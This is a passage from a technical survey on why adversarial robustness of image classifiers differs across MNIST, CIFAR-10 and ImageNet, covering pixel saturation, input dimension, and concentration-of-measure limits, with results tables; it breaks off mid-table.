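Some conflict between robustness to different norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh proved that it is for an artificial dataset in which each example has one strong feature and many weak ones that are informative only in combination. An ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature, and an ℓ∞ attacker can shift all the weak ones slightly. For suitable perturbation limits, no classifier's average accuracy against the two attackers is better than chance. Real digits may not behave this way, and a later method improved the MNIST result.

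Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, changed the training attack so that every step tries a move suited to each of the three norms and keeps the one that raises the loss most. With the same three budgets, the resulting network reached 58.4% on MNIST and had fewer threshold filters than networks trained with the earlier methods.

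Maini and colleagues also ran the experiment on CIFAR-10, which allows a comparison between the datasets.

| Training and test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MNIST's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 90.3% | 50.7% | 39.6 |
| ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks | 58.4% | 47.0% | 11.4 |

Robust accuracy falls by 32 points on MNIST when the defence has to cover all three norms, but by fewer than four on CIFAR-10. The budgets differ between the datasets (CIFAR-10's are 0.03, 0.5 and 12), and other choices would change these results. Still, MNIST's lead over CIFAR-10 shrinks from 40 points to 11, which suggests that much of its advantage is specific to the ℓ∞ norm.

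### Changing the pixel values but keeping the picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their pixel values. To isolate the effect of pixel values, Ding, Lui and colleagues altered them within each dataset while keeping the pictures recognizable, then trained and tested new networks on each altered version (*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, 2019).

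A reversible change to the images leaves the best possible clean accuracy the same, because a classifier could undo the change first. But it can affect robust accuracy, because the attacker's budget applies to the altered images.

Ding and colleagues added grey to MNIST images by smoothing them. They replaced each pixel with the average of a small square around it if that average was brighter than the original value. White strokes stayed white but gained a grey border, which grew with the size of the square. They also made a version with no grey by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1.

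For CIFAR-10 they removed grey by saturation, which pushes each pixel value x away from the middle:

x̂ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

At level p = 2, pixel values don't change. At higher levels they move towards 0 or 1, and at p = ∞ each colour channel is fully on or off. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4, 0.83 at level 8 and 0.91 at level 16. Levels below 2 pull values towards grey.

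The table shows selected results at budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The last column is for the adversarially trained network.

| Images | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy | Mistakes caused by the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% | 0.8 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 4.1 |
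| MNIST, smoothed over 3×3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 91.3% | 7.7 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5×5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% | 9.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8×8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (greyer) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% | 44.5 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 42.2 |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 0.5 |
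| CIFAR-10, level ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 0.3 |

With standard training, smoothing hardly affects clean accuracy on MNIST, so the digits are no harder to read, but robust accuracy falls by 12 points from the original images to the most heavily smoothed ones. On CIFAR-10, saturation at level 16 lowers a standard network's clean accuracy by only 2.1 points, while robust accuracy rises by 36.2 points. The robust accuracies are probably too high because they were measured with ordinary PGD, using 40 steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. However, the differences between versions of each dataset are so large that a stronger attack is unlikely to reverse the trend.

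Evidence that doesn't depend on any particular attack also supports the claim that rounded digits are easier to defend. Ding and colleagues trained a network with a method that proves an upper limit on its error under attack. The limit was 3.00% on rounded MNIST, with 97.65% accuracy on clean images, and 37.70% on original MNIST.

At level 16 and above, the attack causes almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, but the adversarially trained network still misclassifies about 20% of clean images. A standard network reaches 92.9% on the level-16 images by using the shades that remain. The adversarially trained network reaches 79.9%, about the same as a standard network trained on images with no intermediate shades (80.3%). We would expect this if adversarial training had taught the network to threshold the pixels and ignore the remaining shades.

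Ding and colleagues checked two other effects of saturation. One is that it limits the changes an attacker can make. A pixel value at exactly 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, so across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, full saturation shrinks the region of permitted changes by a factor of roughly 2^2,990. This limit doesn't seem to be why saturated images are easier to defend, because letting attacks go below 0 and above 1 didn't make them succeed much more often. Robust accuracy fell from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated CIFAR-10 and from 98.1% to 96.1% on rounded MNIST.

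Removing grey also moves images of different classes further apart, so a fixed budget covers less of the distance between them. To test whether this explains the robustness, Ding and colleagues lowered the contrast of the rounded digits until their classes were as close together as those of digits smoothed over 3×3 squares. Robust accuracy was 98.6% on the low-contrast digits and 91.3% on the smoothed ones, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Thresholding explains this result well. The low-contrast digits have pixel values of about 0.09 and 0.91 instead of pure black and white, but an attacker with a budget of 0.3 still can't push either value past the midpoint. Thresholding requires only an empty range between dark and light that is more than twice as wide as the budget.

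Saturation would not defend ordinary photographs. In these experiments the attacker changes images that are already saturated, but in practice the attacker would change the photograph first, and saturation would then magnify the change. At level 8, changing a mid-grey value from 0.5 to 0.531 before saturation changes it from 0.5 to 0.75 afterwards. More training can't remove the grey from photographs, so this part of MNIST's advantage comes from the images themselves. Even with grey pixels, though, large-scale training has raised robust accuracy on unsaturated photographs well above 2017 levels.

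### Fashion-MNIST has the same format but more grey

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, but its images of clothes have shading and texture, so they contain more grey pixels. If MNIST is easy to defend because its pixels are nearly black or white, Fashion-MNIST should be harder to defend, and turning its grey pixels black or white should make it easier.

Ding and colleagues tested both predictions with their MNIST set-up, which implies a budget of 0.3. On the original Fashion-MNIST images, a standard network reached 92.7% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network reached 81.2% clean accuracy and 65.3% robust accuracy, compared with 95.1% robust accuracy on MNIST. They then used an edge detector to turn the images into black-and-white line drawings. The drawings contain less information, and the standard network's accuracy fell to 88.3%, but the adversarially trained network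 improved to 87.2% clean and 86.6% robust accuracy.

The attack added 15.9 percentage points of error on the grey-shaded Fashion-MNIST images and 0.6 on the black-and-white versions. As with saturated CIFAR-10, the network makes almost all of its mistakes on the black-and-white versions even without an attack. Fashion-MNIST therefore falls between MNIST and CIFAR-10. It has grey pixels like CIFAR-10, and its classes are harder to tell apart than MNIST's digits even when the grey is removed.

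An edge detector removes fabric patterns and filled areas as well as binarizing the image, so it doesn't test binarization alone. Rounding Fashion-MNIST's pixels to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5 would match the MNIST experiments more closely. Ding and colleagues describe Fashion-MNIST's pixel values as closer to those of natural images, but they don't report what share of its pixels are grey to compare with MNIST's 6%.

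### Digits and objects in the same images

Smoothing and saturation change the images but not the task. In *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021) instead kept the same images and changed the task. They enlarged MNIST digits to CIFAR-10's format and averaged each one with a CIFAR-10 photograph, so every blended image showed a digit over an object. They then trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object.

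They used three architectures and trained 20 networks of each for every task, with matching starting weights. All had standard training. The attack was FGSM at budgets up to 0.3, and the score was

R = (1 / (0.3 · f(0))) · ∫ f(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to 0.3

where f(ε) is accuracy at budget ε. R is thus the average share of clean accuracy that a network keeps over the whole range of budgets. A score of 1 means that the attack has no effect.

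| Architecture | MNIST | Blended, name the digit | Blended, name the object | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Blending a photograph into the digit images roughly halves the score for naming digits, and pixel values can explain at least part of the drop. In a blended image, pixels from the black background take values from 0 to 0.5 and pixels from the white ink take values from 0.5 to 1, depending on the photograph. Rounding at 0.5 would still recover the digit from a clean image, but there is no longer a gap between the dark and light values, so many pixels are close enough to 0.5 for an attacker to push them across it.

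The task also matters. On the same kind of blended image, networks that classify the digit score about three to six times as high as networks that classify the object, so pixel values can't explain the whole difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to adversarial training, because Kunhardt and colleagues didn't use it, and FGSM is a weak attack. Some of the advantage of naming digits may also come from the digits standing out more than the objects. White ink always adds 0.5 to a pixel in the blended image, while blending halves the object's original contrast.

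## Input dimension and image resolution

An ImageNet crop has 150,528 pixel values, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. One common explanation for why adversarial training helps less on ImageNet is that each extra pixel gives the attacker another value to change. Networks with standard training do become easier to fool as images get larger. But extra pixels don't rule out a robust classifier, and adversarial training removes at least part of this added vulnerability.

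### How small changes add up

Consider a classifier that computes a single linear score from the pixel values,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and chooses between two classes by the sign of s. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε who wants to raise the score adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises by

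ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

If the weights have an average size of 0.01, an attack with a budget of 4/255 moves the score by about 0.12 on an image with 784 pixel values and by about 24 on one with 150,528. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score on the larger image by only about 0.06.

Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument in 2014 to explain why tiny changes fool classifiers. It carries over to neural networks because, within a small enough budget, the loss is close to a linear function of the pixels. The entries of the gradient then take the place of the weights, and an ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack follows the gradient and raises the loss by about ε times the gradient's Euclidean length.

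Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that a network's weights get smaller as the image grows. The example assumes that they stay the same size. Before training, programmers set the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each unit. This keeps signals from growing or dying out as they pass through the layers. A unit that reads d pixels therefore has weights of typical size 1/√d, and the sum of their absolute values grows like d × 1/√d = √d. Going from MNIST to ImageNet then multiplies the effect of an attack by about 14, instead of the 192 that weights of constant size would give.

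Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same rule holds for whole networks of fully connected or convolutional layers with ReLU units, as long as the weights have their random starting values. A deeper or wider network has more paths from each pixel to the output, but the weights along each path are smaller, and the two effects cancel. The Euclidean length of each logit's gradient therefore doesn't depend on the input dimension d, and the gradient's entries shrink like 1/√d. The theorem doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50, which have shortcuts around their layers.

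Under the theory, the effect of an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of ε is proportional to ε√d, which is also the largest possible ℓ2 change. At the usual budgets, this equals 8.4 for MNIST, 6.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. MNIST is the easiest of the three to defend, even though input dimension and budget alone would make it the hardest and CIFAR-10 by far the easiest. Something else must therefore outweigh the dimension effect.

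### Extra pixels also help the classifier

The linear argument covers how extra pixels help the attacker but not how they can help the classifier. Suppose the images in one class are brighter than those in another by 0.1 at every pixel. A classifier that averages all d pixels gives each one a weight of 1/d. These weights add up to 1 at any image size, so the attacker can shift the average by at most ε, while the difference between the classes stays at 0.1. If the pixels also contain independent noise, a larger image is easier to classify, because averaging removes more of the noise.

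A larger input dimension d hurts robustness only if the network's gradient entries shrink more slowly than 1/d. With the usual random starting weights, they shrink like 1/√d, which is too slow. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the classifiers rather than the images, and argue that for images "higher resolution should help, not hurt".

To test whether training corrects the problem, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64×64, 128×128 and 256×256 by copying pixels. Copying adds no information, so any loss of robustness must come from the network. They trained a separate convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength, all with the same number of parameters.

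Clean accuracy was the same at every size. With little or no adversarial training, though, the sum of the absolute gradient entries grew linearly with √d, as the theory predicts for untrained networks, and the networks became easier to fool. Stronger adversarial training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it. Clean accuracy fell almost not at all at first, but began to drop at around the training strength where the growth had nearly stopped. Networks with strong adversarial training had the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at all four sizes, as though they had shrunk the images back to 32×32 before classifying them.

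The attack in this experiment could change each pixel by only 0.08% of the full range, about a fortieth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The result therefore doesn't show that adversarial training removes the whole effect at 8/255. Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and the difference grew with √d. The networks had apparently learned to keep their gradients small near the training images, but partly returned to their untrained behaviour elsewhere.

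### Enlarged MNIST

Copying pixels can also be used to calculate exactly how the best achievable robustness depends on image size. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) replaced each MNIST pixel with a b×b block of copies of itself. The images become 56×56 with b = 2 and 112×112 with b = 4.

They proved that the limit on ℓ2 robustness grows in exact proportion to b. If an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can fool every possible classifier of ordinary MNIST on at least a share p of the digits, then an attacker with a budget of bε can fool every possible classifier of the enlarged digits on at least the same share. The proof turns a classifier of large images into a classifier of small ones.

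1. Take any classifier F of enlarged digits. Build a classifier of ordinary digits that first enlarges its input and then applies F.
2. By assumption, the attacker can fool this combined classifier on a share p of the digits with changes of length at most ε.
3. Enlarging an attacked digit copies every entry δᵢ of the change b² times. The squared length of the change rises from Σδᵢ² to b²Σδᵢ², so its length is multiplied by b.
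4. A change of length at most bε therefore fools F on each of those digits. Since F could be any classifier, the claim holds for all of them.

The reverse also holds. If a perturbation budget of bε is enough to fool every classifier of the enlarged digits on a share p of images, then a budget of ε is enough to fool every classifier of the original digits on the same share. Enlarging the digits therefore multiplies the budget needed to fool the best classifier by exactly b.

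1. Take any classifier G of ordinary digits. Build a classifier of enlarged digits that first averages each b×b block into one pixel and then applies G.
2. By assumption, the attacker can fool this combined classifier on a share p of the digits with changes of length at most bε.
3. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Averaging a block whose b² entries change by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on therefore leaves a squared change of at most (Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …)/b². Adding up the blocks, the length of the whole change shrinks by a factor of at least b, to ε or less.
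4. A change of length at most ε therefore fools G on each of those digits.

For example, raising one pixel of a 28×28 digit by 0.3 is a change of ℓ2 length 0.3. The matching change to a 56×56 version raises four pixels by 0.3 and has ℓ2 length 0.6. The ℓ2 limit doubles, but the change to each pixel is the same. The ℓ∞ limit stays the same, because copying pixels doesn't alter the largest change and averaging can't increase it.

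Real networks followed this rule only after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 28×28, 56×56 and 112×112 digits, changing only the fully connected layer to fit the image size. With standard training, the networks for larger digits were far easier to fool. After adversarial training, the ℓ2 change needed to fool the network doubled from 28×28 to 56×56 and doubled again at 112×112. Adversarial training removed the whole disadvantage of larger images, at least when the extra pixels are copies.

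Shafahi and colleagues suspect that their adversarially trained networks come close to the theoretical limit, partly because the networks' robustness scales with image size as predicted. This is weak evidence, since a network with half the best possible robustness at every size would scale the same way. They also measured robustness with PGD, which badly overestimated the ℓ2 robustness of the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2017. An overestimate by the same factor at every size wouldn't change the doubling, but the networks would be further from the limit than they appear. 56×56 MNIST has about as many pixel values as CIFAR-10 and is much easier to defend, so dimension isn't the main difference between datasets.

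### The same pictures at four resolutions

Enlarging an image by copying its pixels is a special case, because a larger photograph normally shows more detail. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so every version shows the same scene, with more detail at larger sizes.

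They used three datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

For each dataset and resolution, the researchers trained four types of network in four ways: standard training, adversarial training, standard training on JPEG-compressed images, and standard training on denoised images. This made 192 networks in all. The attack took small gradient steps until the label changed, and the researchers recorded the mean squared change, the average of δᵢ² over all the pixel values. Their main measure is the mean squared change large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

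From the most robust network at 64 pixels to the most robust one at 400, this number fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. If extra pixels did no harm, it would stay the same at every resolution, as it does for the best classifier of enlarged MNIST.

Multiplying the mean squared change by the input dimension and taking the square root gives the ℓ2 length of the change. The table gives this length for ResNet-50 on Food-30, where adversarial training made it the most robust network at all four resolutions.

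| Pixels a side | Input dimension | Mean squared change, standard training (millionths) | Mean squared change, adversarial training (millionths) | ℓ2 length, adversarial training | ℓ2 length if extra pixels did no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 13.5 | 316 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 4.9 | 149 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 2.1 | 86.5 | 4.1 | 7.9 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 1.7 | 56.8 | 5.2 | 12.3 |

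The attacker needs a larger perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64, so the network is more robust as measured by the raw ℓ2 norm. That norm grows from 2.0 to 5.2, but it would have to reach 12.3 to grow in proportion to the image's width. The typical change to a single pixel value therefore falls from about 4.5 levels of an 8-bit image to about 1.9.

The theory for untrained networks predicts a much steeper decline. If the Euclidean length of the gradient and the gaps between the network's scores don't depend on the input dimension, then neither does the length of the change needed to fool the network. The mean squared change would then fall in proportion to the input dimension, or 39-fold from 64 to 400 pixels per side. It actually fell about 8-fold with standard training and 5.6-fold with adversarial training. Extra pixels therefore hurt both networks, but training offset much of the effect.

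Adversarial training also didn't become less useful on larger Food-30 images. It multiplied the mean squared change that ResNet-50 could withstand by 23 at 64 pixels and by 33 at 400. On ResynthDB, however, the factor fell from about 7 to about 4.

### Why the decline varies so much

The 15-fold fall on VegSeed comes partly from comparing different networks, because EfficientNet was the most robust at 64 pixels and ResNet-50 at the larger sizes. On VegSeed, the mean squared change fell 5.6-fold for adversarially trained ResNet-50, the same as on Food-30, and 30-fold for EfficientNet. Input dimension rose by the same amount for both networks, so the harm from a larger input depends heavily on the network.

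The effect of resolution also depends on the task. On ResynthDB, the mean squared change for adversarially trained MobileNet fell more than 300-fold, far more than even the theory for untrained networks predicts. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution does more damage when a classifier relies on weak cues. That would fit this dataset, where all the generators worked from the same prompts and the classifier has to recognize a generator instead of an object. If generators leave faint, fine patterns, shrinking the image to 64 pixels would remove many of them and force the network to use coarser ones that are harder to disturb.

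Results from one of the four networks hint at why larger images are easier to attack. This network uses CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI that first resizes every picture to 224×224, so the encoder receives the same number of pixel values whether the original picture has 64 pixels a side or 400. With standard training on Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the network still fell 6.5-fold as the original pictures got larger, so the number of inputs to the encoder can't be the reason. A likelier reason is that changes to a 64-pixel picture can produce only coarse, smooth patterns after enlargement, while changes to a 400-pixel picture can also produce fine ones.

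The way the researchers did adversarial training may have exaggerated the decline for adversarially trained networks. The training attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01 and stopped at the first wrong label, with no fixed budget per pixel. If each step had a fixed Euclidean length, as in the usual form of ℓ2 PGD, no training attack could move an image by more than 2.0 at any resolution. This is about the length that fools the 64-pixel network on Food-30, but only a sixth of what the 400-pixel network would have to withstand for the extra pixels to do no harm. A training budget that grew with the side of the image might have given better results. The limit on the training attack wouldn't explain the 8-fold fall for ResNet-50 with standard training, which involved no attacks.

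The main measure also excludes images that the network misclassifies without an attack. Networks for larger images usually had higher clean accuracy, so they could classify more images correctly overall at very small attack budgets. At larger budgets, the networks for smaller images classified more images correctly.

### Averaging limits the damage

The averaging step in the enlarged-MNIST proof implies that the images themselves do not force the decline in the 2026 experiments. This inference applies to any photograph, but it is not a finding of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

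Take a classifier for 64×64 images and use it on 256×256 images by first averaging each 4×4 block into one pixel. An attacker now changes the large image. In every block and colour channel, the square of the average change is at most the average of the 16 squared changes. Taking the mean over all blocks gives

mean squared change after averaging ≤ mean squared change before averaging

The two sides are equal only if the attacker changes all 16 values in each block by the same amount. Averaging partly cancels any finer pattern, and it completely removes a checkerboard that raises half of the pixels and lowers the other half by the same amount. So an attacker on the 256-pixel image needs a mean squared change at least as large as an attacker on the 64-pixel image does. The same holds for an ℓ∞ budget, because an average of changes can't exceed the largest of them.

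For Food-30, this suggests that a 256-pixel classifier that first averaged blocks of pixels could withstand a mean squared change of about 316 millionths, compared with 86.5 millionths for the network trained directly on 256-pixel images. The first number is approximate because the researchers shrank their images by interpolation instead of block averaging, and a network for averaged images would need its own training.

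For the same pictures and the same budget per pixel, the best possible robust accuracy is thus at least as high at 256 pixels as at 64. If a network does worse on the larger images, the cause is its training or the functions it can represent. Any part of the gap between MNIST and ImageNet that comes from input dimension is therefore not a fundamental limit.

Averaging discards detail that may separate similar classes. A classifier that averages first can be no more accurate on clean images than the best classifier of small images. Ideally, adversarial training would keep the useful detail and ignore only the part that an attacker can easily change.

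There is some evidence that adversarial training can benefit from higher image resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues merged similar ImageNet classes into a small dataset of 12 classes and about 80,000 images of 256×256 pixels. They compared PGD training on the full images and on shrunken copies. The networks trained on full images had a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, even though vulnerability still rose with dimension in the same way as on enlarged CIFAR-10.

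The two studies measured different things, so this result need not contradict the results on Food-30. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used very small attacks and compared vulnerability at a given level of clean accuracy. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how large a change it takes to fool a network on nearly all the images it gets right. Extra detail can raise accuracy under a weak attack even if it is the first thing a strong attack destroys.

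### Higher resolution on ImageNet

ImageNet photographs are usually larger than 224×224, so researchers can keep more of the original pixels by testing a model at a higher resolution. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) did this with networks adversarially trained only on 224×224 images. They enlarged the test images without further training and kept the ℓ∞ budget the same. Increasing the resolution from 224×224 to 320×320 roughly doubles the number of values the attacker can change.

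The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-B, their most robust type of network, which is convolutional and has 89 million parameters. They trained it at a budget of 4/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Pixels a side | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1% | 64.6% | 53.0% | 29.5% |
| 224 (as in training) | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 30.4% |
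| 256 | 76.9% | 67.9% | 57.3% | 31.0% |
| 288 | 77.7% | 68.6% | 57.2% | 29.8% |
| 320 | 77.2% | 68.4% | 56.6% | 27.9% |

At the usual budget of 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 56.1% at 224 pixels to 57.3% at 256, then fell to 56.6% at 320. The other seven networks that Singh and colleagues tested this way also did best at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 points over 224. If more pixels by themselves reduced robustness, robust accuracy should have fallen as soon as resolution rose above 224.

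The gain comes from fewer mistakes on clean images, not from better resistance to attack. At 4/255, the attack lowers accuracy by 19.8 points at 224 pixels, 19.6 at 256 and 20.6 at 320. Clean accuracy rises by more than a point over the same range, which is enough to lift robust accuracy slightly. Under a stronger attack, at 8/255, the drop grows from 45.5 points at 224 pixels to 49.3 at 320, and robust accuracy falls by 2.5 points instead. In the Food-30 experiments, extra detail also helped against small changes and hurt against larger ones.

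Part of the improvement may come from object size rather than added detail, since enlarging an image also enlarges the objects in it, and a network may recognize them better at one size than at another. The experiment shows that a moderate increase in input dimension doesn't lower ImageNet robustness at the usual budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra pixels.

Changing the resolution during training leads to a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision transformer, on small ImageNet images for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and then on 224×224 images for 20 more. Their baseline used 224×224 images throughout. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD at 4/255, so AutoAttack would probably give lower numbers.

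| Pixels a side in the long first stage | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mistakes caused by the attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 75.5% | 54.5% | 21.0 |
| 160 | 74.7% | 53.9% | 20.8 |
| 112 | 73.0% | 52.5% | 20.5 |
| 96 | 70.0% | 49.9% | 20.1 |

Using 112-pixel images in the first stage gives the network a quarter as many pixels to learn from but lowers robust accuracy by only 2.0 points. Nearly all of the difference between the rows is in clean accuracy. The attack lowers accuracy by about the same amount in each row, so training for a long time on large images doesn't seem to make a network noticeably more vulnerable than training on small ones.

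However, the short second stage is essential. Without it, robust accuracy was more than ten points lower, at 39.3% for the network trained on 112-pixel images and 43.2% for the one trained on 160-pixel images. The larger images may not explain the whole gain, because the second stage also used a stronger training attack, with three steps instead of one.

The record ImageNet model, with 71.0% robust accuracy, relied much more heavily on low-resolution training. According to the code release by Wang and colleagues, it processed 5.12 billion training samples at 84×84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224×224 and 6.4 million at 336×336. More than 99% of its adversarial training samples therefore had 21,168 pixel values, about a seventh as many as a standard ImageNet crop.

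## Variety within a class and the limits on any classifier

Averaging blocks of pixels shows that a large image need not be harder to defend than a small one, but not how robust the best classifier of either could be. Photographs of cats differ from one another far more than handwritten sevens do, and this variety might itself limit robust accuracy, whatever the network or the training. Such a limit provably exists for classes that fill enough of the space of possible images. Measurements suggest that real photographs fill far too little of that space for the proof to apply, and that the classes in standard datasets are far enough apart for robust classifiers to exist.

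### Concentration of measure

The theorem relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies very close to any region that takes up half the space.

A sphere is the simplest example. Take the Earth's southern hemisphere and add every point within a tenth of the Earth's radius (about 640 km) of it. The enlarged region covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, a hemisphere with an added band of width ε covers at least

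1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. With ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the input dimension of CIFAR-10, the part left uncovered is less than one seven-millionth.

On a unit sphere, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so with 3,072 coordinates a typical one is about 1/√3,072 = 0.018. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly every point is close to the equator. The same is true for any other way of cutting the sphere in half.

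Suppose a classifier assigns some class at most half of the sphere. The other labels then cover at least half, and almost every point is a short step away from one of them. No choice of shape avoids this, because among regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere grows the least when a band of fixed width is added around it. If the images of the class are spread over the whole sphere, an attacker can fool the classifier on nearly all of them.

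### The theorem for images

Images with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in an n-dimensional cube, and Shafahi and colleagues proved a result for the cube similar to the one for the sphere. It depends on how concentrated a class is, which they measure by U, the highest value of the class's probability density. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has a density of 1 everywhere, so U = 1, the lowest possible value. A class spread evenly over a millionth of the cube's volume has U = 1,000,000.

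Take any classifier that assigns at most half of the cube to a class, and draw a random image from that class. With probability at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier either mislabels the image already or mislabels it after some change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε. The published theorem has −2πε² in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a typing error. The proof gives −πε².

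The proof has four steps.

1. Let R be the region that the classifier assigns to the class. It fills at most half of the cube, so the region with other labels fills at least half.
2. Enlarge the region with other labels by adding every point within ε of it. The enlarged region misses at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.
3. The missed points are the only safe ones. They lie inside R and more than ε from any wrong label.
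4. The density of the class is never higher than U, so the probability that a random image is safe is at most U times the volume of the safe points. Subtracting this from 1 gives the result.

In step 2, the main step, Shafahi and colleagues compare the cube with a cloud of normally distributed points, for which mathematicians already knew which regions grow least. Applying a function to each coordinate spreads the cloud evenly over the cube and shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π). A step of length ε in the cube therefore reaches at least as large a share of the points as a step of length √(2π)ε in the cloud.

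For a class with U = 1, changes of length 1 can fool any such classifier on at least 99.3% of images. A change of this length alters a typical pixel value by fewer than five of the 256 brightness levels in an image in CIFAR-10's format, and by less than one level in a 224×224 colour image. If U stayed the same as images grew, high-resolution images would be impossible to defend.

The theorem is much weaker for an ℓ∞ budget. The same formula holds, but ε can't usefully exceed 0.5. At CIFAR-10's 8/255, the formula gives a negative probability even when U = 1, which is uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues found regions of the cube that grow almost as slowly under ℓ∞ changes as the formula allows, so a better proof could not strengthen the result much. The theorem also assumes that the classifier labels every point in the cube. It would not apply to a classifier that could answer "don't know",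 although an attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region.

### Enlarged MNIST against CIFAR-10

To separate variety from input dimension, Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 pixel values, with their enlarged 56×56 MNIST digits, which have 3,136. Both datasets have ten classes. Because the dimensions nearly match, a change of a given ℓ2 length has about the same average size per pixel value in both.

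CIFAR-10 was far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the images rather than their dimension. Neighbouring pixels in a digit are nearly always alike, so the digits occupy a small part of the cube and U is very large. Photographs vary in more ways, which should lower U and strengthen the theorem's guarantee of adversarial examples. The researchers conclude that the limit on any classifier's robustness is probably lower on CIFAR-10, and that weak training explains only part of the difference.

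That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, which measured the robustness of particular networks, not the limit for all networks. Shafahi and colleagues didn't estimate U for either dataset. The datasets also differ in their pixel values, and enlarging the digits leaves their pixels as close to black and white as before. Because PGD overstates the ℓ2 robustness of adversarially trained MNIST networks, the true difference in robustness may be smaller than the measured one.

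### Photographs fill very little of the cube

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the premise that image classes are spread out, using their datasets of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), dishes (Food-30) and AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB). For each class, they drew the smallest box around its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary independently. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

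so that the volume is e^(−λn). A box that filled the whole cube would have λ = 0. A value of 0.80 means that the sides of the box have a typical length of e^(−0.80) = 0.45, where the cube's sides have length 1.

| Average λ of a class | 32×32 | 48×48 | 64×64 | 96×96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

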